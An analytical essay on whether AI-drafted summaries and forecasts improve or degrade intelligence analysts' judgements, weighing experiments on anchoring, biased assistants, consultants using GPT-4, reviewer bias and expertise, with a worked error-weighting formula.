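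The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) from the Alan Turing Institute. The study drew on interviews, focus groups and a simulated exercise with senior officials. It recommended standard wording for AI's limitations, technical detail on request, training for analysts and decision-makers, and optional expert briefings before high-stakes decisions. It also called for formal accreditation of AI systems, with each organisation checking that a system suits the problem at hand.

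Most of this advice is about how to inform the minister, who receives the assessment after any bias has affected the analyst. Accreditation could help earlier, by exposing misleading accuracy figures like the one in Rastogi and colleagues' experiments. Hughes and colleagues also point out that analysts who avoid AI could miss patterns in datasets too large for people to read.

Officials in the study were more willing to trust AI-enriched intelligence when non-AI sources supported it. This is sensible if someone has checked that those sources don't repeat an earlier AI summary. The recommendation to train decision-makers to "build their trust" is harder to defend. Training that raises trust in good and bad assessments equally is no improvement, so it should be judged by whether decision-makers get better at telling them apart.

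## Whether AI assistance improves analysts' judgement on balance

No safeguard tested so far reliably stops a wrong AI draft from influencing its readers. An agency could still do better with AI than without it, because the drafts are often right. The pessimistic view is that analysts' judgements will get worse, and the argument for it has four premises:

1. AI-generated analysis contains errors or slants that matter.
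2. Analysts move towards it.
3. They move further than its accuracy warrants.
4. Review by colleagues and managers does not remove the excess.

In 2026 a researcher within the US intelligence community, who also proposed the prompt records and audits, made a broader version of this argument. In the researcher's view, earlier technology gave analysts more data and faster processing but left the reasoning to people, whereas generative AI takes part in the reasoning. It suggests hypotheses, finds patterns and writes the story that connects them, so it can shape how an analyst sees a problem before there is any conclusion to check. Human colleagues do this too, but an LLM can do it repeatedly, at every stage of the work.

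The researcher expects analysts to give too much weight to text that sounds authoritative, and to accept it uncritically when they are short of time. Junior analysts may learn less because they spend less time working through problems with mentors. Analysts may also come to favour the most common interpretation of events. Their job would change from making sense of the evidence to judging an LLM's interpretation of it.

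The researcher offers no measurements to support this argument, and its predictions about mentoring would take years to test. The researcher also asserts that AI cannot think, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim, because a draft can mislead or help an analyst whether or not the LLM that wrote it can think.

### Errors, slants and the pull towards them

There is plenty of evidence that LLMs drop caveats, change a text's tone and overstate confidence, and their forecasts can also be biased. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2025), Chen, Green and colleagues asked LLMs to forecast short-term share returns from past returns. Individual shares' returns tend to reverse, but the LLMs forecast that trends would continue. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, yet they understated how large the biggest gains could be, which made their confidence intervals too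 narrow. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, adds that better prompts reduced the extrapolation only modestly, even though the LLMs could draw on research about such biases.

An LLM with the same tendency might mislead the analyst who covers country A. If A's aircraft had entered B's airspace 4, 7 and 11 times in the past three months, the LLM might forecast 15 entries for the next month, with a narrow range, although such monthly counts often fall after a rise.

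The best objection is that an error matters only if it changes the judgement. A summary that reports 82 tanks instead of 80 is wrong but harmless. Short-term share returns are also close to unpredictable, and almost everybody forecasts them badly, so the bias in the forecasts doesn't show how often an LLM would mislead an analyst about troop movements.

The best-supported premise is that people move towards AI advice, because they did so in nearly every experiment. The main exception is the group of US national security professionals who heavily discounted advice from both algorithms and people.

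### How much excess reliance does harm

Analysts who move too far towards an AI's estimate can still end up better off than they would have been without it. The earlier formula for the variance of the combined error shows why. With h and a for the analyst's and the AI's typical errors, c for their covariance and w for the weight on the AI, it multiplies out to

V = h² − 2w(h² − c) + w²(h² + a² − 2c)

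At a weight of zero, V equals h², the analyst's own variance. As w rises, V falls until w reaches the best weight, then climbs again. It returns to h² when

w = 2(h² − c) / (h² + a² − 2c)

This is exactly twice the best weight, so an AI estimate that deserves some weight does harm only if the analyst gives it more than double what it deserves. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the analyst is typically off by 20 points and that the errors are independent.

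| AI's typical error | Best weight on the AI | Weight above which the analyst does worse than alone | Error if the analyst moves halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 | none | 12.5 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 16.0 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 22.4 |

If the AI is more accurate than the analyst, giving its answer any weight between 0 and 1 does not make the analyst's judgement worse, because even copying the answer would be an improvement. The four premises alone therefore don't establish the pessimistic conclusion. The AI must also be less accurate than the analyst on the kind of question at hand, and the analyst must misjudge this badly enough to give the AI's answer more than twice the right weight.

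The calculation treats the analyst's own estimate as fixed, but an analyst who has an AI summary may read less and make a worse estimate. Suppose the AI is typically off by 25 points. An analyst who reads all sixty reports is off by 20, and can cut that to 15.6 by giving the AI's estimate the best weight. If the analyst reads only ten reports because the summary seems sufficient, and is then off by 30, even the best weight reduces the combined error only to 19.2. Nearly all the benefit is gone, since reading every report without the AI gives an error of 20. Skipped reading may therefore do more harm than anchoring on the AI's number.

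### Forecasts with a deliberately biased assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging experiment. In it, 991 online participants answered six questions about future events, with a bonus for accuracy. Some were given an LLM assistant that was meant to be bad. The answers were not yet known, so neither the participants nor the LLMs could look them up.

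The participants could consult an LLM throughout. One group's assistant had instructions based on the habits of very accurate forecasters, such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for errors in its own reasoning. Another group's had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker LLM that gave no numerical predictions and did not discuss forecasts.

Both of the stronger assistants improved accuracy, by 24% to 28% compared with the control group. Without one question that produced extreme results, the improvement was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the biased one.

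This is a reason not to assume that people do worse when they use a slanted AI. They may have used the biased assistant's facts and ignored its bias, or its forecasts may have been better than theirs despite the instructions. The second explanation fits the formula. Someone who knows little about a question makes large errors alone, so they should give even poor advice considerable weight. An analyst who has covered country A for ten years has less to gain from such advice.

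The experiment also has no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the control group would have done better with no assistant than with one that refused to discuss forecasts. The gain might come from having a stronger model, from seeing a number, or from both. The experiment used only six questions, and removing one of them changes the results.

Schoenegger and colleagues also predicted that the assistants would make the group's combined forecast worse by pulling people towards similar answers, but the data did not consistently support this. However, each participant had a separate conversation and could ask for different things, whereas five analysts who all read the same summary are more likely to reach similar judgements.

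### Consultants and a task that GPT-4 got wrong

A large experiment on professionals found both a benefit and a harm from AI assistance. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports on 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in writing prompts. Although the results were published recently, they come from an old model, the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023.

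About half of the consultants did up to 18 short tasks on developing a new shoe, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Those with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and received clearly higher marks for quality.

The other participants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They received interview notes and a spreadsheet that looked complete, but its figures were misleading without details from the notes. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong answer if someone gave it only the instructions and the files.

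| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time, in minutes | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the recommendation (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The brand task resembles intelligence work more closely than most of the tasks in this field. An analyst may have a large set of figures on tank movements and one remark in a human source's report that changes what the figures mean. Although the consultants were doing a familiar kind of work and their bonuses partly depended on it, AI cut the share of right answers by 19 percentage points on average. Training didn't help, and the trained group did worse than the untrained one, though that difference could be due to chance.

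Because the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would fail, the experiment shows that AI can make professionals less accurate but not how often it does, and whether an agency gains overall depends on that frequency. Suppose AI lowers accuracy by 19 points on questions of this kind and raises it by 6 points on all others, about the gain that Sun and colleagues measured on reasoning questions. The agency would break even if AI lowered accuracy on 24% of its questions. Below that share, it would get more answers right with AI, but it might still be worse off if those questions were also the most important.

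The models of late 2026 are far better than GPT-4, and many could probably solve the brand task. They will still fail on some questions, and analysts may find it hard to tell in advance which ones. A related problem appeared in the hiring experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, where people who read the model's reasoning made less use of information that the model lacked.

### Whether reviewers catch what analysts miss

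The consultants' experiment is also relevant to the premise that review doesn't remove the excess. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Without AI, wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 and right ones 6.0, so coherence was a weak sign of a right answer. AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations by about 1.4 to 1.8 points, to roughly 7. A reviewer who judged by coherence alone would have preferred a wrong answer written with AI to a right answer written without it.

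The estimate for wrong answers is imprecise because there were only 105 across all three groups. Also, the graders' job was to judge the argument, not to look for mistakes. An agency's reviewers can ask to see the sources, as someone eventually did in the case of the Chinese ship. Review is most likely to fail where reviewers read only the draft or rely on the same AI summary as its author.

### The case for adoption

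Two articles in the CIA's journal start from the demands on intelligence agencies rather than analysts' biases. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues that accelerating technological change puts agencies under growing pressure to radically change how they work so they can meet their customers' demands. Schlickenmaier proposes new investments and policies, and warns that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it notices.

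*AI and Expertise*, written by a working counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. A policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles, and so delegates both the observing and the interpreting to an intelligence service. On this view, an analyst who hands part of the work to an LLM is doing what the policymaker already does. The question is then which parts to delegate and who can tell whether the work is good. Judging the work takes expertise, which an agency might lose if its analysts delegate the tasks through which they acquired it.

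Other writers make similar arguments. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that using AI only to speed up each step of the standard sequence of collection, processing, analysis, production and dissemination misses the chance to reconsider the sequence. It notes that this sequence became popular just after the Second World War, when information was scarce. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), also from the CIA's journal, recommends teams that combine AI's computing power with human reasoning and judgement, especially where conditions change fast.

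No measurements support these arguments either, but the one about volume could hold even if AI made each assessment slightly worse. Suppose a minister has four questions a day. Without AI, an analyst answers one of them with a typical error of 20 points and the minister guesses at the other three with an error of 35, so the average error is about 31 points. With AI, the analyst answers all four with an error of 25, and the minister is better informed overall.

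The average doesn't show what happens to the question that the analyst would have chosen to answer alone. If that question was whether A will attack B, an increase from 20 points to 25 could outweigh the improvements on the other three. Volume is therefore a good reason to use AI on questions that nobody would otherwise have time for, but a weaker reason to use it on the few that already receive a team's full attention. Edmondson's worry that speed displaces deep understanding applies most to those few.

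### Human-written summaries also anchor and frame

Much of the evidence against AI summaries compares them with the original text or with no summary. But an agency's alternative is often a colleague's summary, and people also drop caveats and put their favourite facts first. The Israeli analysts whose estimates differed by almost ten months had seen a figure attributed to human assessors. According to Markus' Academy, Green's research finds that LLMs show the same biases as people, including optimism, overconfidence and framing effects. If so, a slant in AI summaries is not by itself a reason to prefer a colleague's.

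A colleague has some advantages over an LLM. A colleague who has read all sixty reports can answer a question about the one the summary left out. Different colleagues also have different slants, whereas one LLM may repeat the same slant in thousands of summaries. This variety is lost if everybody reads the same colleague's summary.

The LLM also has the advantage of being easy to test. An agency can run the same reports through it a hundred times, varying the order of the reports or the wording of the question, and count how often the summary omits the bridging equipment. A colleague could not be tested this way because they would remember the earlier attempts.

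Whether AI or human summaries serve analysts better depends on how often each leaves out a diagnostic item when summarising the same intelligence reports, and nobody seems to have published those figures. Without them, the studies of AI framing show that LLMs distort what they summarise, but not that analysts would be better off with human summaries. If nobody has time to write a summary, the alternative to using AI is for the analyst to read only the ten most promising reports out of sixty.

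### Better models and less checking

More accurate models make fewer serious errors, but they may also lead analysts to check the output less. In the earlier example, the finished work hardly improved even though the new model made one-fifth as many errors as the old one.

When the kind of question stays the same, less checking can cancel out a moderate improvement in the model but not a large one, because analysts can't pass on more errors than the model makes. In the example, the old model's errors got through in 2% of summaries, so a new model with an error rate of 1% would be an improvement even if analysts stopped checking altogether.

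The strongest reply is that the remaining errors may be of a different kind. An LLM that has become very good at routine exercises might still fail when a country does something it has never done before, which is when a warning matters most. Adversaries who plant false reports will also try to exploit whatever errors the model still makes. If the old model's errors each did 1 unit of harm on average and the new model's each do 5, an error rate of 1% with no checking does more harm than the old 2% did.

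Errors are also hard to count once analysts stop looking for them. To know whether it is above or below this limit, an agency has to keep checking a random sample of summaries, even after the checks find few errors.

### Whether expertise protects analysts

Only a few studies compare how well experienced professionals and lay people resist a bad draft, or compare people with more and less training on the same task. Most experiments use lay people, and it seems plausible that experienced professionals would do better.

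| Groups | What could mislead them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | Wrong suggestions from a supposed AI | Accuracy fell by 36 points among the most experienced and by 60 among the inexperienced |
| West Point cadets and the public | Wrong AI advice about aircraft | Cadets followed it in 8.3% of rounds, the public in 18.2% |
| National security professionals and lay people | Too little use of an algorithm's advice | Professionals used it less and made less accurate forecasts |
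| Intelligence agents and students | Gain and loss wording | The wording affected the agents more |
| Cadets training as intelligence officers and students | A question worded in "days" or "weeks" | The "weeks" estimate was 3.0 times the "days" estimate among cadets and 2.6 times among students |

Experience seems to partly protect against wrong advice, though the experienced radiologists still lost almost half their accuracy. There is no sign that experience protects against framing or anchoring. Experienced analysts may also be more reluctant to use good advice, which is a disadvantage if the AI is better than they are.

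The comparisons are weak evidence because professionals differ from lay people in age, education and much else, and the cadets were still in training. None of the five studies used text from an LLM. The consultants' experiment can't provide the missing comparison because it had no novices. Consultants with shorter tenure were about 12 points less likely to solve the brand task, but that figure combines people with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether experience reduced the harm.

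Differences in feedback may explain part of the pattern. Radiologists can often learn from later tests whether a reading was right, and the cadets saw the right answer after each practice aircraft. The analyst who covers country A may go years without an attack, and so have few chances to learn when to trust an LLM's warning. Deep knowledge of A should still help the analyst notice a false claim about its army, but it is less likely to help with a one-sided summary whose claims are all true.
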